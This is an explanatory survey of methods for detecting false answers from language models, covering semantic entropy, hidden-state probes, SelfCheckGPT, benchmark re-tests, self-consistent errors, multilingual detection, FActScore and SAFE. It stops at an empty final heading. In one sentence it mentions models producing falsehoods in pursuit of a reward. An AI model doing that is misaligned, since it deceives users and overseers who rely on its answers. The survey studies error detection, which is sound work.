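Farquhar and colleagues aim to catch only the false answers they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, even though its instructions are the same.

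The paper explicitly excludes errors learned from false training text (such as common misconceptions), falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A model can repeat any of these in every sample, so the paper warns that the method does not guarantee factuality. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

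How much this matters depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a large share must be, because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on hidden states, even though their labels counted every wrong answer and the classifier could in principle learn to spot any kind of error. But the classifier was simple and had 400 training examples per dataset, so it may have lost mainly because it was weak.

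The word "confabulation" has since acquired a second, nearly opposite meaning. Kim and colleagues, including Yarin Gal, who co-wrote both semantic entropy papers, use it only for confident errors that persist when the question is reworded or the instructions or sampling settings are changed. If any of these variations produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is a confabulation in the *Nature* sense and a semantic illusion in theirs. The two senses overlap, since both cover a model that invents a different wrong birth year each time.

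By their count, 62% of the questions that two open models got wrong were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations in the new sense. When the prompt invited the models to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell to 4%, mostly because the models expressed doubt instead. These results are moderately encouraging for sampling checks, which can catch errors that vary between samples. But the 62% includes errors that can be exposed only by rewording the question, which semantic entropy does not do.

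### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Drawing the extra samples makes an answer five to ten times as expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this cost by predicting the entropy from a single answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state h at one token:

P(high entropy) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the number b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

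To train the probe, Kossen and colleagues had the model answer each question once and saved the hidden state. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict that label from the saved hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the right answers, so any collection of questions can be used. Once trained, the probe needs only one small calculation per check.

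The probe also works on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. It was only slightly less accurate there than at the end of the answer, and using it this early would let an operator refuse a question or start a search without generating a draft.

Across models and datasets, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. These figures measure how well the probes predict semantic entropy, but they don't directly measure whether answers are true. Some of them also overstate how well the probes work. The highest came from a life-science dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct answers, so a probe can score well there just by recognising the type of question.

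A separate experiment offers better evidence that the probes track the model's uncertainty. When the team gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, though its training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well their entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness detect wrong answers. Both did about equally well on questions like those in their training data. On datasets that neither was trained on, the entropy probes scored higher by 0.08 to 0.11 AUROC for very short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for full sentences. This second comparison is more relevant because users rarely ask questions that resemble a training set. Neither kind of probe did as well as full semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

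This saving requires access to hidden states, which closed models do not expose. Token probabilities are a little easier to get. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to score a single answer by comparing its average and highest token entropy with those typical of correct answers. Across eight question sets and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples.

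### Probes for long answers

A "long" answer in Kossen and colleagues' tests was one sentence of about 100 characters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes for answers of several paragraphs. These probes estimate whether each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation, rather than estimating entropy. Each estimate is ready as soon as the model writes the token, so an operator could stop a bad answer before it is finished.

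To get the labels this requires, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such item and mark it as supported or not. They counted items with insufficient evidence as hallucinated, so strictly speaking, the labels measure whether search results support an item. One human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the team planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

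On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe that reads the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. On short trivia answers by the same model, the simple probe scored 0.95 and semantic entropy 0.81. The probe was trained on roughly 25,000 labelled answers, so a classifier on hidden states can beat semantic entropy if it has enough training data. The *Nature* paper's classifier lost to semantic entropy, but these results make that loss weaker evidence that arbitrary errors dominate.

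Obeso and colleagues still consider their probes too unreliable for production. The best probe caught 72% of hallucinated items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. In a test where the system stopped and said "I don't know" whenever the score rose too high, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

They also found a partial way around the access problem. A probe on one model also works on text that another model wrote, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. An operator could therefore run an open model over a closed model's draft, which would take one extra pass. The probes did worse on text from larger models, presumably because the smaller model lacks the information needed to distinguish true statements from false ones.

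### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a single answer can take thousands of tokens. Sampling ten answers requires generating ten such chains.

The reasoning can also leave little uncertainty in the answer itself. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) measured the entropy of the answer tokens in models that reason about images. This measure had an AUROC of 0.49 in one Qwen model, no better than guessing, but 0.72 in a GLM model. The entropy of the reasoning text did better in both. Because the study measured entropy at the token level, it doesn't show that semantic entropy fails in the same way. Each new sample includes its own reasoning, which may lead to a different answer.

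Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested semantic entropy directly, with ten samples from each of seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B. Its average AUROC was 0.741. Simply asking the model for its confidence as a percentage gave 0.745. Their own method reads the reasoning and counts the expressions of doubt, such as "perhaps", and of checking, such as "let me verify":

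ratio = doubts / (checks + 1)

Three doubts and two checks give 3/3 = 1. Combined with the stated confidence, this ratio reached 0.790 from a single answer. The combined score and semantic entropy were level on a second measure, the accuracy of the remaining answers when the system declines the doubtful ones. When the reasoning expressed no doubt, the answer was correct 96% of the time, compared with about 80% overall, but only a quarter of the answers had such reasoning. Closed models often show only a summary of their reasoning, which can make the count unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced doubt-free summaries for only seven of 775 answers, and only four of those seven were correct.

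All the questions in this test were multiple-choice, so two answers mean the same thing exactly when they pick the same option. Grouping by meaning, the step that defines semantic entropy, therefore adds nothing here. The result is better evidence about the value of repeated sampling than about the value of grouping.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that agreement between samples is inefficient when used alone. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) studied three models on 17 tasks and found that agreement performed worse than stated confidence at moderate numbers of samples. Combining the two signals with two samples worked better than using either alone with many more, and raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 on average.

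In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. They scored the decisions by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall across both choices and runs from 0 to 1. The trained model reached 0.80, using about 151 tokens per decision. Semantic entropy over five full answers reached 0.75, and the probability of the least likely token in a single answer reached 0.76. A problem counted as solvable if the model got it right in at least one of five attempts, which is a more lenient standard than whether a particular draft is correct.

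## Sampling checks re-tested, and errors repeated in every sample

Most of the scores above come from teams that tested their own methods on models, questions and labels they chose themselves. Later studies compared many methods, and sampling checks often did worse than their original papers suggest, partly because of how the earlier teams had judged which answers were false.

### Labels made by counting shared words

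Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many papers labelled them with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that its inventor designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the dataset's reference answer, skipping other words where necessary. If that sequence has L words, the answer has a words and the reference has r, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + r)

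An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as false.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2 / (12 + 1) = 0.15 and counts as false. When the reference is a single word, every correct answer of six or more words fails in this way. Another model gave the length of a television season as "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 and counts as true.

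To see how often this happens, the team took 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, had given to Natural Questions. They chose the answers to balance cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. The judge could see the reference answer. Three people labelled each answer, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

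| Labeller | False answers flagged, of 70 | True answers flagged, of 130 | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Both labellers caught 67 of the 70 false answers, but ROUGE also rejected 100 true ones. One passage of the paper contradicts these figures by describing ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors. ROUGE presumably does better on ordinary answers, since the sample favoured answers on which the labellers disagreed. An appendix says they disagreed on all 200, but then they could not both have caught 67 of the false answers.

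The choice of labeller also changes the model's measured accuracy. Mistral answered 7.8% of Natural Questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39% according to the LLM judge.

### The same detectors with better labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ten samples per question, and three question sets with roughly 3,600 to 4,150 questions each. The AUROCs below are for Mistral on Natural Questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens were, on average, under the model, and EigenScore measures how far the hidden states of the samples spread out.

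| Detector | ROUGE labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, the best detector in this table only counts the tokens in the answer. ROUGE labels long answers false, so any detector whose scores rise with length does better by making the same mistakes. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89 on Mistral's answers, and semantic entropy's was 0.63. The team raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 by repeating the sentences of each answer four times, which adds no information. They had also adapted a detector of their own, eRank, which reached 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 with the judge's. They present it as an example of how bad labels can mislead people who develop detectors.

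The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is more usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage reflects that guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

Semantic entropy held up best. Averaged over the three question sets, its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. With the judge's labels, it was the best detector for both models when the prompt contained no example answers. The 2023 paper on semantic entropy used word overlap for its labels, so its figures are open to this criticism. The *Nature* experiments used GPT-4 to label answers, and their average of 0.79 is not far above these results.

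Length remained a fairly good detector even with better labels, because false answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, semantic entropy reached 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. The best length measures scored only about 0.02 lower, with variation in length between samples reaching 0.751 for Llama and average sample length reaching 0.713 for Mistral. Without the examples, the gap grew to between 0.07 and 0.08.

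So length rivals semantic entropy only under some prompts, and a developer would have to find out which length measure works for a given model. Refusals may also have improved length's results, because the study counts them as false answers and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a one-word answer. Llama declined 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions when it was given the examples. Still, measuring the length of a single answer takes almost no computation, so it is a sensible baseline for any detector to beat.

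### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Janiak and colleagues did not include SelfCheckGPT, but *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark published in June 2026, tests it alongside 15 other detectors. Its 17 datasets include questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. All the detectors score the same answers, and those that need samples use the same five per input. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer by comparing it with the references, and the benchmark excludes responses in which the model declined to answer.

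The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight question-answering datasets. Some supply a passage, so the labels mix factuality with groundedness. The last column gives the benchmark's reported time to check 100 answers, measured on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.737 | 0.626 | 441 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.729 | 0.621 | 444 |
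| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.590 | 444 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.666 | 4.5 |
| Model states its confidence | 0.685 | 0.619 | 11 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.716 | 0.769 | 174 |
| Trained classifier on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.809 | 4.6 |

On both models, perplexity beat the sampling checks at about a hundredth of the cost. An operator that can read token probabilities would need a good reason to use sampling instead. Asking the model to judge its own answer worked much better than sampling on Qwen, but slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT on Llama. The trained classifier was the most consistent method here, but it had an advantage because it learned from labelled answers to questions in the same dataset. The sampling checks need no labels, which a new product often lacks.

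Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version scored 0.920 with Llama 3.1 8B, the best result of any detector. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.666 and the classifier 0.769. Semantic entropy scored 0.509 on mathematics with the same model, which is close to guessing, presumably because long solutions, like whole biographies, rarely entail each other even when their final answers match. On one-sentence news summaries, no detector scored above 0.68 with that model.

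Two features of the design may understate what sampling checks can do. The first is the number of samples, since the *Nature* version of semantic entropy uses ten. This matters less for SelfCheckGPT, which gained little on the biographies beyond about five. The second is the size of the models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters in the full comparison. But the sampling checks did no better in a partial test with Llama 3.3 70B. On TriviaQA, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.720 and semantic entropy 0.702, while the model's judgement of its own answer scored 0.858. Leading commercial models are far stronger than any of these, so the ranking could still change.

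Semantic entropy's low scores also conflict with Janiak and colleagues' results. With the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA, they measured 0.832, while *OpenHalDet* measured 0.709. *OpenHalDet* used half as many samples, and a different entailment model because the usual one would not run in its software. Neither study shows how much each change contributes to the difference in scores. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods, so an operator should test its own implementation instead of relying on a published score.

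People did not certify the benchmark's labels. The benchmark also uses the test data to set the direction of each detector's score, so a detector that tends to rank false answers as safer than true ones, with an AUROC of 0.4, would appear in the table at 0.6. No AUROC in the results falls below 0.5, so readers cannot tell a weak detector from one that ranks answers backwards.

### When every sample repeats the mistake

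Tan and colleagues define self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, precisely enough to count them. They take the model's answer r₀ at temperature 0 and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong r₀ is a self-consistent error if

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r₀

where ≡ means that two answers entail each other, as in semantic entropy. The test is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 per sample, all 15 samples will match only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The count also depends on the settings, since a higher temperature or more samples would expose some of these errors.

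The team counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So as a model improves, sampling may miss a growing share of its remaining errors. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

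Tan and colleagues built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers to compare how hard the two kinds of error are to detect. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied. Another model labelled the answers by comparing them with references, and people disagreed with one of the 300 labels they reviewed. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
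|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same classifier, trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. Much of this result follows from how the team chose the errors. If every sample agrees, the entropy is 0, and no correct answer can score lower. The method can then at best tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC falls below 0.5 when some correct answers vary between samples and so look riskier than the errors. The 0.88 also overstates how well the method works, because that test set contains only errors on which the samples disagreed.

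The other rows are more informative because the team did not use these methods' scores to sort the errors. All of these methods also did worse on the self-consistent errors. The model gives these errors higher probabilities than its other errors, and even its hidden states differ less clearly between these errors and correct answers. A classifier can still find many of them, but it does less well when its training questions come from another subject.

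### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. The Llama model is larger and comes from another company, so two models of similar size and training might share more errors.

Their method, the cross-model probe, uses this difference without having the second model write anything:

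1. The first model, M, answers the question, and a classifier computes an error score s_M from its hidden state.
2. A second model, V, reads the question and M's answer.
3. Another classifier, trained on V's hidden states, computes a second error score s_V.
4. The program combines the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is set to the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers had trained only on trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. This check needs only one pass over existing text, whereas SAC3's second model has to answer several versions of the question.

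The gain depends heavily on the size of the second model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the first model's classifier alone scored 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but the 70B model's classifier scored 0.874 by itself. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model no weight. Most of the gain in these cases came from having a model ten times as large read the answer. An operator able to run such a model might prefer to have it answer the question, though reading an answer takes less compute than writing one.

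The cross-model probe also needs labelled answers and access to the second model's hidden states. Like the probes for long answers, it can check a closed model's text if the operator sets λ to 1. The experiments cover only short answers.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. Suppose a draft gives a footballer's birth year as 1980 instead of 1978. If it then mentions a debut in 1998, it will probably give the player's age as 18. That age is also false, but the model may show little uncertainty about it because it follows so naturally from the wrong birth year.

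*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude searched the web for each claim and labelled it as supported or unsupported. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8B model. The 8B model made fewer unsupported claims overall. After a supported claim, its next claim had a 29% chance of being unsupported, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The ratio implies that the 8B model's chance was about 50% after an unsupported claim.

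Within runs of consecutive unsupported claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first. For the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. Across the four models, there were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the check produced a weaker signal on most of the errors.

Chakrabarti argues that this weakness applies to any detector that uses only the model's own probabilities. The argument compares the model's probability for each possible next token, p_M, with that of a stronger model, p_O:

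δ = log p_M − log p_O

Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The variance measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the possible tokens. Calculating it requires the stronger model's probabilities as well as the first model's. After a false claim began, the first model's token entropy fell by half within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to fall by half.

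The formula does not prove that such detectors must fail. A quantity that cannot be calculated from the model's own probabilities can still correlate with one that can. The entropy figures show that later false claims score lower than first ones, but they do not compare later false claims with later true ones. A detector works by ranking false claims above true ones, so if true claims late in an answer also have low entropy, the ranking may be just as good there. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the study does not directly compare detectors.

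SelfCheckGPT may be less vulnerable than the paper predicts, and the paper did not test it. SelfCheckGPT draws each sample from the original question, so a sample may not repeat the draft's wrong birth year. If another sample says 1978 and gives the age as 20, comparing it with the draft can expose both errors.

Another experiment supports the idea that a stronger model adds useful information. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the program changed the first model's token probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. The stronger model must run alongside the first throughout, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit, not a method ready to deploy.

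### Languages with less training text

All the detector scores so far are for English, apart from one multilingual dataset in *OpenHalDet*. Models make many more errors in languages with little training text, so detectors might fail there too. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three sets of questions about places and two sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

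On questions about capitals, the models averaged 77% correct in English and about 28% in Bengali. A classifier on their internal values, trained and tested in the same language, fell much less, from an AUROC of 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali. The sampling checks were also fairly stable. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC differed between the two languages by about a sixth as much as accuracy did, and semantic entropy's by about a fifth as much.

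This comparison makes the detectors look somewhat more robust than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero, while a detector that guesses still has an AUROC of 0.5. On the multiple-choice science questions, the models' average accuracy was 31% lower in Bengali than in English, and the classifier's AUROC was 18% lower. Guessing gets a quarter of those questions right, so the models and the classifier each lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

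The classifiers did better than the sampling checks in every language. But Datta and colleagues used the n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT, which was much weaker than the entailment and prompt versions on the original biographies. Their labels for the questions about places may also be less reliable outside English. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule matched human judgement in over 95% of English cases but only about 88% of cases in other languages. In another script, a correct answer could count as false if it spelled a place name differently from the reference.

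The classifiers worked in other languages only if their training data included those languages. When Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on English answers about capitals and tested it in Urdu, its AUROC was 35% lower than in English, which puts it at about 0.52. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu AUROC to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a classifier trained on Urdu alone.

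## FActScore and SAFE: checking a long answer claim by claim

Most of the checks so far look for signs of doubt in the model, so they often miss errors that the model makes confidently. A checker can instead compare the answer with an outside source. This is simple for a one-line answer, which is either right or wrong, but a 150-word biography can contain both true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies in *FActScore*, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If one error makes the whole answer count as false, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout, and nearly every long answer fails.

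FActScore therefore splits an answer into claims, which the paper calls atomic facts, and reports the share that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a], over all claims a in A

Here A is the list of claims in the answer y, C is the source, and 1[…] is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. The definition assumes that it is never debatable whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

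FActScore measures the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, which can differ from the share that are true. To gauge the difference, the team searched the rest of the web for support for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found it for three.

Refusals do not count, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Short answers have a similar advantage, because a model that states only the claims it is most likely to get right will make few errors. The paper's formula does not correct for length, but the software that Min and colleagues released lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences. The software recognises refusals only if the user turns that feature on.

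### What the human annotators found

Min and colleagues first computed the score by hand. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a chatbot with a search engine) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the texts into claims, and annotators corrected the result, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them further in 18%. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. These checkers were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test. Two of them labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those claims, depending on the system.

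InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, and its score would be 50.0% if each refusal counted as zero. Its accuracy fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure.

PerplexityAI's score is surprisingly low for a system that could have copied the Wikipedia page, partly because irrelevant claims count as failures. It often pasted in search results about something else, and excluding the irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85%. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36% of supported sentences had one, compared with 38% of unsupported sentences.

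### Replacing the annotators with a program

Human labels cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into claims. For each claim, a retrieval program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model reads them and answers "True or False?" In one variant, a second program estimates how likely each word of the claim is, given the Wikipedia text, and the claim must pass both checks. The table compares the resulting scores with the human ones.

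| Who labels the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and word probabilities | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

ChatGPT accepted most of what the other models had made up when it had no passages to check against. Providing passages brings its estimates much closer to the human scores, and the paper reports an error below 2%. But that figure requires choosing the best method for each system, and someone scoring a new model has no human labels to identify it. The less suitable of the two recommended methods is off by 5 to 10 points.

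A small error in the average can also hide many wrong labels. If a program accepts ten false claims out of 100 and rejects ten true ones, its average is perfect. This hardly matters for ranking models, but a check before delivery has to find the particular claims that are wrong. Min and colleagues measured that ability by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

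In detecting unsupported claims, ChatGPT with passages reached an F1 of 0.88 on InstructGPT's biographies, 0.80 on ChatGPT's and 0.66 on PerplexityAI's. Flagging every claim would give 0.71, 0.58 and 0.31. The LLaMA variant had a lower F1 on all three (0.83, 0.71 and 0.53), but its average scores were closer to the human averages for two of the systems. This is because its errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while ChatGPT mostly erred by marking unsupported claims as supported.

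Some mistakes come from associations the judging model learned in training. The LLaMA model accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, even though it was given Wikipedia passages. Missing evidence was a more common cause. Of 30 errors ChatGPT made when given passages, 21 involved claims for which the retrieved text contained no direct evidence.

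Min and colleagues also had the same LLaMA model judge claims against fresh samples, as SelfCheckGPT does. Its F1 was 0.66 on claims from InstructGPT and 0.48 on claims from ChatGPT, compared with 0.79 and 0.62 when it used Wikipedia passages instead.

The absolute score depends heavily on which models split the text and judge the claims. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with two open models, Olmo for splitting and Gemma for judging. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1 under this version, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 under the two original methods. The order of ten models was the same as under the first original method, and the correlation with both was above 0.99. So FActScore is fairly reliable for ranking models, but an operator can't set a threshold of 0.7 with one version and apply it to another. When Gemma judged claims that people had corrected, its scores were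 within about six points of the human ones, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the splitting.

### SAFE: searching the web for each claim

FActScore works best when one page covers the subject, as with a biography. For answers on other topics, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. In their method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a language model does the following:

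1. It splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889".
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It sends queries to Google about each remaining claim, reads the results and labels the claim supported or not supported.

The rewriting step matters more here than in FActScore, where the person's page is already known, because a search for "it opened in 1889" could return pages about many unrelated things.

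The third step, which removes irrelevant claims, can also remove relevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's steps on five texts containing 211 claims. SAFE dropped 11% of the claims as irrelevant, but 58% of those were relevant. One was the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. SAFE does not search for evidence about dropped claims, so any false ones do not affect the score.

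Wei and colleagues also produced LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote to draw out long, detailed answers. One asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund. To compare models on these questions, they needed a score that a model couldn't raise by writing very little. With S supported claims, N unsupported ones and a target of K supported claims, they define:

precision = S / (S + N)

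recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is 0 if S is 0. Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is 1.00/1.425, or about 0.70.

K has a large effect on the score. With K at 32, recall is 1 and the same answer scores 0.89. With K at 64, an answer of eight claims, all supported, scores only 0.22. An answer with 64 supported and 36 unsupported claims scores 0.78, higher than the first answer's 0.70, despite having more than three times as many unsupported claims. That may be acceptable in a benchmark of thoroughness, but an operator deciding whether to deliver a draft should probably look at precision alone.

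### Did SAFE beat the human annotators?

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies and compared its labels with the human ones. The labels matched on 72.0% of the claims. *Long-form factuality in large language models* reports that SAFE was right on 76 of a random sample of 100 disagreements, and concludes that language models "can outperform crowdsourced human annotators". SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the human annotators.

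With only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 83%, which would still favour SAFE. The sample size matters less than who settled the cases and what evidence they could use. The FActScore annotators were told to judge by English Wikipedia alone, whereas SAFE could use anything on the web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator following the instructions would correctly mark it unsupported, and a judge with access to the whole web would then count the disagreement as a win for SAFE.

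The annotators' agreement with one another suggests that something like this happened. Wei and colleagues report that SAFE was right four times as often as the annotators in the 100 disputed cases, so the annotators were right in about 19. Even if both sides were right wherever they agreed, the human labels would then be only about 77% accurate overall. Two people with that accuracy, choosing between two labels and making mistakes independently, would agree about 65% of the time. The FActScore annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, so most of their supposed mistakes must have been shared, which could result from a common rule about sources but not from carelessness.

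Critics focused on the annotators' qualifications. The paper had described SAFE's performance as "superhuman", and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The article called for a comparison with expert fact-checkers. Marcus had done what he called a quick read and, according to the text of his post on ForkLog, could not tell much about the human subjects. The FActScore paper partly fills this gap. The annotators earned $15 to $25 an hour and had passed a test, so they were not typical crowd workers, but they were also not professional fact-checkers who could choose their own sources.

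So the experiment gives good reason to think that SAFE's labels often measure factuality better than Wikipedia-only labels do. It doesn't establish that SAFE would label claims more accurately than a careful person with the same search engine. Also, nobody checked the 72% of claims where the two sets of labels agreed, and both may be wrong on some of them.

### One sentence through the splitting step

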